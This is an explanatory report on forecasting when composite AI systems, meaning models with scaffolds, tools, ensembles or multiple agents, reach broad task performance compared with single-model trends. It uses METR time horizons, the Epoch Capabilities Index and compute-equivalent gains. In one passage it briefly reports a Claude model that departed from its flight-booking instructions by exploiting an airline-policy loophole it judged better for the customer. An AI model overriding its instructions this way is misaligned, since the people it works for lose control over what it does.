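# Forecasting when composite AI systems reach broad task performance, compared with single-model trends

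## What is a composite AI system, and what would a timeline for one predict?

A composite AI system consists of several distinct parts, at least one of them an AI model, that developers combine outside the model's training. The other parts can be a search engine, a calculator, a program that checks answers, or more copies of the same model. Examples include a chatbot with a web browser and a program that uses a language model to generate a thousand solutions to a coding problem, tests each one and submits whichever passes.

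Forecasts of when "AI" will manage some range of work often don't specify whether they mean a model by itself or a model with a lot of other software around it. The choice can change the predicted date substantially. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which the best language model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%. A system that drew many samples from the existing model and tested each one might reach 80%. The example is based on AlphaCode, a Google system for contest programming that worked in this way. Extrapolating from the model's own score would put 80% far in the future, even though a system using that model had already reached it.

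### The parts and their names

Today, *model* means a trained neural network. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 policy documents, defines a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the exact specification of how to compute with them). A large language model takes in text and produces text. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, it has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. It can write a request to use a calculator, but another program has to run the calculator.

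The program around the model is the *scaffold*, which many engineers call a harness. In a coding product, the scaffold gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model generates, returns the results to it and determines when to stop. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions and "harness" for the loop that executes them, but acknowledges that several well-known products use "harness" for everything except the model. This distinction does not affect forecasting.

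An *agent* is a model in a scaffold that acts in steps and responds to what happens, such as a program that reads the code around a bug, edits it, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The word has no widely accepted definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out, and recent attempts to define it describe a spectrum whose components include autonomy and goal-directed behaviour. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that a test of an agent measures the scaffold and the model working together.

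In a *multi-agent system*, two or more agents exchange messages or share work. For example, one agent might split a research question into pieces, hand each piece to a sub-agent with its own scaffold, and assemble the replies. A simpler system, an *ensemble*, runs several attempts or several models on the same task, then selects or merges the answers, for instance by majority vote. Its members don't need to communicate.

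All of this uses *inference compute*, the computation spent on running a model rather than training it. Asking a model the same question 32 times takes roughly 32 times the inference compute of asking it once, but no additional training. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench, for example, has technical tasks such as building a Linux kernel from source, which an agent either completes or does not.

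### Where the boundary runs

Researchers usually call composite AI systems "compound" AI systems. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the term to a February 2024 essay by Zaharia and colleagues, first published on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. The essay loosely defines a compound system as "a system that tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components". These components can be repeated calls to one model, external tools, or retrievers (programs that fetch relevant documents). *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) observes that people use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline".

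*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tightened the definition. It defines a compound AI system as "a set of distinct components, including at least one AI model", that takes inputs of a specified form and produces outputs of a specified form to complete a task. Each component must take in or produce data of a different form from what the whole system takes in or produces. Any processing of data outside the models, such as combining or formatting it, must also be outside the training routine.

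The condition about training does most to distinguish compound systems from single models. The condition about form is less reliable. A system might put the same question to five copies of a model and return the majority answer. Each copy takes in a question and gives out an answer, just as the whole system does, so read literally, the condition excludes it. Yet Schiestle and Imbrie list the aggregation of repeated model calls among the possible components, so it seems best not to rely on the condition about form.

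Chen and colleagues write a compound system as $f(L, C, D)$, where $L$ is the set of language models, $C$ the set of other components and $D$ the design that connects them. The formula is only notation, but $D$ matters for forecasting because the same models and tools perform differently under different designs. The date when composite systems reach a given level of performance therefore depends partly on when somebody finds a good enough design. Chen and colleagues do not count a model that developers have only trained further on specialised data as a compound system, since that refines the model without adding other components.

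Mixture-of-experts networks are a hard case for these definitions. Such a network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that sends each input to a few of them. After OpenAI released GPT-4, observers argued over whether it was one model or a system of eight. Under Schiestle and Imbrie's definition, it would be one model if developers trained the gate together with the experts, so that one pass through one trained network produces the output, and a compound system if an independent gate chose among eight separately trained models. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking whether the parts are usable on their own. Experts that can produce an answer only together, through their gate, belong to one model.

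Reasoning models are harder to classify. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers, and a product that runs one long chain is still a single model. If the product instead runs 32 chains and returns the most common answer, it is an ensemble, because the code that counts the votes is not part of the trained network. This is true even if the customer sees one model name and pays one price. Google did something close to this when it launched Gemini. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects, it sampled 32 chains and returned the top answer if enough of them agreed, and otherwise used a plain answer. Zaharia and colleagues report a score of 90.04% with this procedure, which gave Google the record. With an ordinary prompt containing five worked examples, they report 83.7% for Gemini, which put Google behind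 OpenAI's GPT-4 at 86.4%.

If developers also train the model to merge its own parallel chains, the test of training no longer clearly separates single models from composite systems. Counting sequences is a clearer rule for assigning dates. Under this rule, a single model is one trained network, run in one sequence of reasoning and actions with only a minimal scaffold, and anything that launches several sequences is composite. The rule can be hard to apply to commercial products because outsiders often cannot see how many sequences they run.

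Schiestle and Imbrie count prompt engineering as a compound system, because something outside the training turns the user's question into a form that draws a better response. The EU's AI Act uses an even broader definition. Sun and colleagues explain that, under the Act, a model becomes a "system" as soon as somebody adds a user interface. Both definitions are defensible for their purposes, but neither is useful for comparing when composite systems and single models will reach broad task performance. Nobody can test a language model without prompting it, so there would be no single models left to compare. Adding a fixed prompt or a bare interface to a model therefore does not make it a composite system in this report.

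A team of copies of one model counts as a composite system, even though the copies share one set of trained parameters, because they run in separate sequences and software passes work between them. A better model therefore improves both sides of the comparison between single models and composite systems.

### Lead time

Fix a threshold $K$, say 80% on some set of tasks. Let $t_1(K)$ be the date on which a single model first reaches it and $t_c(K)$ the date on which a composite system first does. The lead time is

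$$L(K) = t_1(K) - t_c(K).$$

If a composite system gets there in March 2027 and a single model in November 2027, the lead is eight months.

If we ignore cost, composite systems cannot lag behind single models, because a single model in a minimal scaffold is a limiting case of a composite system. For example, we could attach a calculator to the single model that holds the record on a given date and write a control program that never calls the calculator. The result is formally a composite system, and it scores the same as the model. The best composite system on any date therefore does at least as well as the best single model, so $t_c(K) \le t_1(K)$.

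The argument is about the best system anyone could have built by that date, but the systems people actually build can do worse than the model inside them. Outsiders can also only build around models that companies have released, so a company's unreleased model might pass $K$ before any published system does. If the historical record shows a negative lead on some benchmark, something like this is the likely cause.

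The comparison also depends on the idle calculator being free. Suppose instead that both sides face the same cap on spending per task. If the single model already uses the whole budget, a composite system that adds any priced component to the same run exceeds the cap, so its builder has to use a smaller model or a shorter run. Say the budget buys either one attempt by a large model, which succeeds 60% of the time, or four attempts by a small model, with a free and perfect checker to pick out a correct answer. If each small attempt succeeds independently with probability 25%, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.75^4$, or 68%, and the composite system wins. At 20% per attempt, the chance is 59%, and the large model wins. The checker's price can also change which system wins. If the checker costs as much as one attempt, only three attempts remain, and at 25% per attempt the chance of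 at least one success is 58%, below the large model's 60%.

A comparison at "equal budget" also needs to state which costs the budget includes. Schiestle and Imbrie report a comparison by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who suggested that raising the inference cost of a query from $0.01 to $0.15 might improve performance as much as raising the cost of training from $1 billion to $10 billion. He was talking about one model that thinks for longer, but the same accounting applies to repeated sampling. The extra 14 cents per query add up to the $9 billion saved on training after about 64 billion queries, so spending more on inference is cheaper only below that volume.

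Which version to use depends on the forecaster's question. A forecaster asking when any well-funded actor could first perform a task should ignore cost, within reason. Predicting when ordinary firms will hand over work to these systems requires the equal-budget lead, which may be negative.

Whether a system reaches the threshold depends on how we count successes. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds (pass@$k$) from the chance that all of them do (pass^$k$). An agent that succeeds on 75% of independent attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success in three tries and a 42% chance of three successes. If $K$ is 90%, the agent passes the threshold by the first measure and falls far short by the second. The 98% is useful only if a *verifier*, a test, program or model that judges whether an answer is correct, can find the good attempt.

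### What "broad" adds

*Broad task performance* means competence across most tasks in a stated range, such as all professional work that needs no physical labour. The forecast date depends on both the range and the share of tasks required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at human level or above on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". A forecaster would expect AI to meet that standard much later than one requiring only half of office work.

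A record on one benchmark is weak evidence that a system can perform a broad range of tasks or be useful in real work. Many of the composite systems that set early records were built for narrow tasks. AlphaGeometry, which joined a language model to an engine for symbolic mathematics, performed between the silver and gold medal standards of the International Mathematical Olympiad on geometry problems, but there is no reason to think that the same combination would help draft a contract. Even a benchmark that looks broad can mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in real work. Scores can understate ability as well as overstate it. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench which found that tests could depend on a file location that the task had never mentioned, so an agent might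 fail because of a flaw in the test. In another test, a Claude model "failed" to book a flight as instructed because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

Composite systems probably have a larger lead over single models on benchmarks than on work in general. Benchmark designers like tasks that a program can grade, and on those tasks a system can check its own attempts. Research reports offer no such check, and Anthropic notes that even experts may disagree about what counts as comprehensive.

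A composite system's lead over single models on broad performance can differ from its average lead across separate tasks. Suppose broad performance means handling nine of ten kinds of work, and adding tools and checkers brings forward the three easiest kinds by two years but leaves the dates for the other seven unchanged. The average lead is just over seven months, but the lead on broad performance is zero, because it depends on the ninth kind to be achieved, and that date did not move.

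Unlike a single model, a composite system can become broader when developers add specialist systems to it. For example, they can put a geometry system, a coding system and a medical system behind a program that routes each request to the right one, then keep adding others. Whether such a bundle should count as one system depends on the definition, and some forecasting questions exclude it by requiring a unified system.

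If composite systems lead single models by years, anybody who watches only models will predict a date that is much too late, which is the more dangerous direction to be wrong in. Zaharia and colleagues lean towards a lasting advantage, since they expect compound systems to remain the best way to get the most out of AI even as models improve. If the lead is a few months, the forecast for composite systems is just the single-model forecast with a correction smaller than its error bars. The distinction could also stop being useful because developers train the components into the model, as OpenAI did with step-by-step prompting when it built o1. Hugging Face notes that companies already design some agent products as a model and a scaffold optimised together. If nobody tests the model without its scaffold, there is no separate single-model date to compare with the composite one.

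## How are timelines forecast from the trend of single models?

Forecasters estimate $t_1(K)$, the date when a single model reaches some threshold, by choosing a measure of ability, fitting a curve to the results of released models, and extending it. The main measures are the model's training error, its score on one benchmark, an index of many benchmarks, and the length of the tasks it can finish.

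### From computing power to benchmark scores

Training a language model means adjusting it to predict the next piece of text. Its *loss* is a measure of how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Loss falls smoothly as developers spend more computation on training, and a *scaling law* describes the relationship:

$$\text{loss}(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and researchers estimate the constants $a$ and $b$ from smaller training runs. If $b$ were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the loss by 11%.

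To get a date from this, forecasters also have to project how much compute developers will use each year. Because better algorithms let developers reach the same loss with less compute, forecasters often project *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, counts compute trends and scaling laws among the inputs that carry real predictive signal. Forecasters still have to connect loss to tasks, because we can't tell from a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 whether a model can now fix a bug.

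Benchmark scores are closer to tasks, but they can't rise beyond 100%, so a straight line eventually gives impossible values. Forecasters usually fit an S-curve instead, such as the logistic function

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_0)}}$$

where $x$ is the date (or the logarithm of compute), $x_0$ is the point at which the score is 50%, and $k$ determines how steep the curve is. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 10% one year and 30% the next. A straight line reaches 80% after another two and a half years. The S-curve gets there in about 20 months, because it is steepest in the middle. But if the first score had been 14%, the S-curve would need 28 months. Four percentage points on an early test move the forecast by eight months.

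Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. A benchmark that could challenge the models of 2030 would have no past scores to extrapolate from today. Some forecasters therefore first predict a general capability score from date or compute, then use that score to predict performance on a particular benchmark.

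### One index from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, is a general capability score of this kind. It gives each model $m$ a capability $c_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $d_b$ and a steepness $a_b$, and chooses all of these numbers together so that

$$\text{score}(m, b) \approx \sigma\big(a_b(c_m - d_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The method relies on overlap. If several models have taken both an old benchmark and a harder new one, their results fix the relative difficulty of the two. A later model that has only taken the new benchmark then gets a place on the same scale as models that have only taken the old one.

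Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An earlier Epoch page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the growth at about 15 points a year. The rise has been steady enough to extrapolate, but the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so a forecaster could predict a 14-point rise next year without knowing what a model with that score could do.

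### Task length as a yardstick

Human working time is an easier unit to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. METR's graph of time horizons has become the most widely used evidence on AI timelines. *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the underlying benchmark the "best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

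Kwa and colleagues first measured how long tasks take people. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. Skilled professionals made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, except for 21 tasks without human times, whose lengths the researchers estimated.

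AI agents then attempted every task about eight times each, with automatic scoring. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t = h$, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is one half. Finally, they plotted the logarithm of $h$ against each model's release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

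Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope than in any single model's horizon. If the sample of tasks happens to be easy for AI, every model's horizon rises together and the slope barely changes. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by adding uncertainty about how long the tasks take people to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the analyst could not rule out that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the slope.

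A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks close to its horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running such an agent several times and keeping the best answer would help mainly with the mixed third.

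### How fast is the horizon doubling?

METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its task suite and removed 15 in January 2026. The doubling times estimated with the revised suite depend heavily on the start date of the data.

| Models released | Original suite, 170 tasks | Revised suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

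The revised doubling time measured from 2019 uses the old estimates for models before GPT-4, because METR did not retest them. Changing the tasks made growth since 2023 look about 20% faster, because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Changing the starting year has a larger effect, since measuring from 2024 rather than 2019 cuts the doubling time on the revised suite by more than half.

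The shorter windows might exaggerate the speed of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relates human time to difficulty for AI with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes in early 2025. Both shorter windows include at least part of that period.

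But growth seems to have stayed fast afterwards. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's revised estimate for o3 is 121 minutes. That is 2.6 doublings in ten months, or a little under four months each, all of it above the flat stretch. Two models with wide error bars are weak evidence, but other estimates are close. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot. The capabilities index (ECI) gives similar results. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% reliability. The horizon would then double every 4.3 months if the index rises 14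 points a year, and every 3.7 months if it rises 16.4 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from models on METR's own chart.

By spring 2026 the models were nearly too capable for METR's test to measure. Estimating a 50% horizon requires many tasks on which the agent sometimes fails, and METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, of which only five had human completion times. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one working week, and that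 the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

### From twelve hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{12}\right) \approx 3.8.$$

At four months per doubling, a one-month horizon would take about 15 months to reach, arriving in May 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 27 months, arriving in spring 2028. The 89-day doubling time would give January 2027. An error in the starting point shifts the forecast less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 2.3 times lower, the four-month forecast would slip by about five months.

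Kwa and colleagues forecast the same milestone for between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The seven-month forecast now falls slightly before that range because Opus 4.6 was already well above their trend line. The reported results for GPT-6 Astra, which came out about seven months after Opus 4.6, also fit the faster pace better. By then, twelve hours would have grown to about 40, a full working week, with a four-month doubling time, and to 24 with a seven-month one. This is only a rough check, because the report is second-hand and METR had changed its tasks in between. If we restart from 40 hours, two doublings remain, which would take 8 to 14 months from September 2026.

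All of these dates are for a system that fails half the time, and most employers would want better. In Kwa and colleagues' data, a model's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, so a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% can do tasks of only two to three hours at 80% reliability. Closing that gap takes another 2 to 2.6 doublings. The forecast for month-long tasks then becomes 23 to 26 months at the faster pace (early 2028) and 41 to 45 months at the slower one (the second half of 2029). This assumes that both horizons keep growing at the same rate, as they roughly did in the original data, doubling every 207 and 204 days.

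If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, the logistic formula implies that the 90% horizon is about 13 times shorter than the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of three or four minutes. Even with a four-month doubling time, models would reach month-long tasks at 99% reliability about 31 months later than at 50%. Nobody has verified the curve at such high reliability. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

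### What the trend leaves out

METR's main suite consists of self-contained tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring. Its human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than insiders would. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. If the same ratio held for long projects, a "one-month" task might take an experienced employee between 9 and 33 hours. The ratio probably shrinks on longer work, since newcomers learn as they go, but automating a month of a newcomer's work is still easier than automating a month of an expert's.

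Real tasks are also messier. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 factors, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works, and found that models did worse on messy tasks of the same length. Work that passes an automatic test can still be unacceptable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

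Messiness delays the forecast by a fixed amount if it only lowers performance, but by more each year if it also slows growth. Kwa and colleagues found similar growth on their messier and cleaner tasks, which supports a fixed delay. Naam argues that the gap is widening, using data on how AI companies use their own agents. He calculates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026.

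OpenAI's figures suggest that both sides could be partly right. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's logistic curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon from the same curves rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, and at that pace it would take a year and a half to double. This is a rough calculation from four percentages, and it extrapolates far below two-hour tasks. OpenAI's researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. But the result suggests that agents in real work are getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones, so a forecaster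 who requires 80% reliability shouldn't assume that the two horizons grow together.

Time horizons also leave out cost, although METR limits how much text an agent can process in a run. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computation a day in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September, and that researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Some of the growth in what agents accomplish may come from spending more on them. An agent could therefore manage a month of work well before it is cheaper than a person.

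A trend line also doesn't include the causes of progress, so extending it assumes that compute, algorithms and research effort will keep contributing as they have. Some evidence suggests that their contribution has already changed. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found scores on the company's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. If time horizons everywhere grew faster by the same factor, they would reach a working month in eight months instead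 of 15.

There are good reasons not to make that adjustment yet. METR itself cautioned that the index covers easily verified tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

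### The scaffold inside the baseline

METR measures the time horizons of agents, though people describe them as properties of models. It chooses a scaffold for each model by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, and the options include commercial coding products such as Claude Code and Codex. It then runs the agent six times on each task and averages the results instead of picking the best attempt, so the measurement is not an ensemble. If its scaffold doesn't launch further agents, the agent counts as a single model under the rule of counting sequences, but the baseline already includes the effect of its tools.

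A comparison between METR's trend and a more elaborate composite system therefore leaves out whatever the basic scaffold contributes. Scaffolding may also affect the trend's slope, because METR has not used the same scaffold for every model since 2019. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed significant changes to the current tool-calling setup. METR's own comparisons of scaffolds have shown fairly small differences, but even a small contribution would matter if it grew every year. If the horizon doubled three times a year and better scaffolds accounted for half of one doubling, holding the scaffold fixed would lengthen the doubling time from four months to 4.8, and the step from 12 hours to a working month would take 18 months instead of 15.

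## How much do the parts around a model add, and how many months is that worth?

A composite system's *uplift* is how much better it performs than a single model on the same tasks. To convert uplift into lead time, a forecaster has to know how long single models take to improve by the same amount.

### Gains measured in training compute

Uplifts on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Adding a calculator might raise a model's arithmetic score by 30 points and adding a web browser might raise its score on factual questions by 10, yet the 10 points could be much harder to gain by training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on one scale by asking how much more training a plain model would need to catch up. The *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which training compute would have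 to grow to match the improvement from an added component. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Measure the score $p$ of a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute $C$.
2. Add the component and measure the new score $p^*$.
3. Estimate the training compute $C'$ at which a model without the component would score $p^*$.
4. Divide: $G = C'/C$.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they could often only put a lower limit on $G$. For example, Toolformer, a small language model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train. It outscored GPT-3, which took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. A plain model would therefore need at least 20 times the compute to match it on those tests. This estimate counts the effects of all other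 differences between the two models as effects of the tools, and Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in any single estimate.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" covers five types of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for further training. Most of the enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI, which took part in it, puts the typical gain as equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute.

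Some of these enhancements, such as better data and fixed prompts, don't involve composition. The largest gain in the survey comes from further training. Teaching a model to follow instructions improved its results on instruction-following tests as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. The categories relevant to composite systems are tools, scaffolding and solution choice, and their gains are smaller.

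### From a gain to a number of months

Suppose the best single-model score on an index rises by $g$ points a year along a straight line, and a composite system built today scores $u$ points more than the best single model. Single models will cover that distance in

$$L = \frac{u}{g} \text{ years.}$$

On an index that rises 14 points a year, an uplift of two points is worth 52 days.

A compute-equivalent gain needs a logarithm, because compute grows by a factor each year instead of a fixed amount. If effective compute grows $r$-fold a year, it grows by a factor of $r^L$ in $L$ years. Single models catch up when $r^L = G$, so

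$$L = \frac{\ln G}{\ln r} \text{ years.}$$

For example, if developers used five times as much training compute each year and better algorithms tripled what each unit of compute achieved, $r$ would be 15. A gain of 10 would then be worth $\ln 10 / \ln 15 = 0.85$ years, or about 10 months. The table applies this calculation to some of the composite systems in Davidson and colleagues' survey.

| Added component | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the system, relative to before | Lead if $r = 15$ |
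|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 1× | over 13 months |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on one question-answering test | 1× | over 11 months |
| Agent that searches over possible solutions (LATS) | over 10 on one coding test | about 80× | over 10 months |
| Trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on one maths test | 200× | over 14 months |
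| Selection among thousands of programs (AlphaCode) | about 6 on one coding test | under 2× | about 8 months |

Doubling $G$ adds only three months, so errors in it matter fairly little. The result depends more on $r$. If effective compute grew only fivefold a year, a gain of 10 would be worth 17 months.

Each lead in the table applies only to the tests on which the component did well. Extra training compute usually improves a model across the board, while a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else, so a component with a 13-month lead on Toolformer's tests could give no lead on most office work. We also can't add the rows together, because two components, such as a browser and a search engine, may fix many of the same errors. The second would then add almost nothing. Two components that are each worth a factor of 10 would give a factor of 100, or 20 months, only if their effects multiplied.

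The formula also holds $G$ constant. If better scaffolds doubled $G$ every year, the lead of composite systems over single models would grow by three months each year. A follow-up for SaferAI, which works on quantitative risk assessment for advanced AI models, contains only "very rough estimates" of how fast such gains grow over time. Its conclusion is that the data are insufficient without new experiments, especially on how well different enhancements combine.

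### What Pro modes add

OpenAI has sold several models in both an ordinary and a "Pro" form, which allows a comparison on newer systems and a broader range of tests. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel computation when it answers. OpenAI described the Pro mode of GPT-5 in the same way. These descriptions don't include how many sequences run or how the product merges them. Still, the parallel runs make the Pro form a composite system, and the ordinary form is a natural baseline for it.

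On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-5 Pro at 150.5, and GPT-5.5 at 158.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. At 14 points a year, these gains of 0.5 and 2.7 points are worth a little under two weeks and a little over two months. Scores shift when Epoch AI adds new results to the index. The table uses a later edition, from September 2026, in which Epoch AI published 90% confidence intervals. The last column counts the days from each Pro mode's release to the first higher score by a model that was not a Pro mode. It assumes that this model ran in a single sequence.

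| Model | Ordinary score | Pro score | Lead from $u/g$ | Days until a single model scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 147.5 (146.0–151.3) | 12 days | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 (fixed by the scale) | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) | 8 days | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 46 days | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 54 days | 49 |
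| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 79 days | 47 |

The formula works reasonably well for the three later pairs and badly for o3 and GPT-5. It assumes that single models improve smoothly, but they improve in jumps, every month or two. A composite system with even a tiny uplift holds the record until somebody releases a better model. For leads this short, the release schedule matters about as much as the uplift.

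The two scores in each pair have overlapping intervals. If the errors for GPT-5.5 and its Pro mode were independent, the uplift of 3.0 points would have a 90% interval from about −1 to 7, or anything from a slight lag to a lead of six months. The true interval is probably narrower, because an unusually easy or hard benchmark would shift both scores in the same direction. The Pro mode also scores higher in all five pairs, so there is probably some uplift, but its size is much less certain. Refitting the index nearly doubled the uplift for GPT-5.2, from 1.0 to 1.8 points, although the products had not changed.

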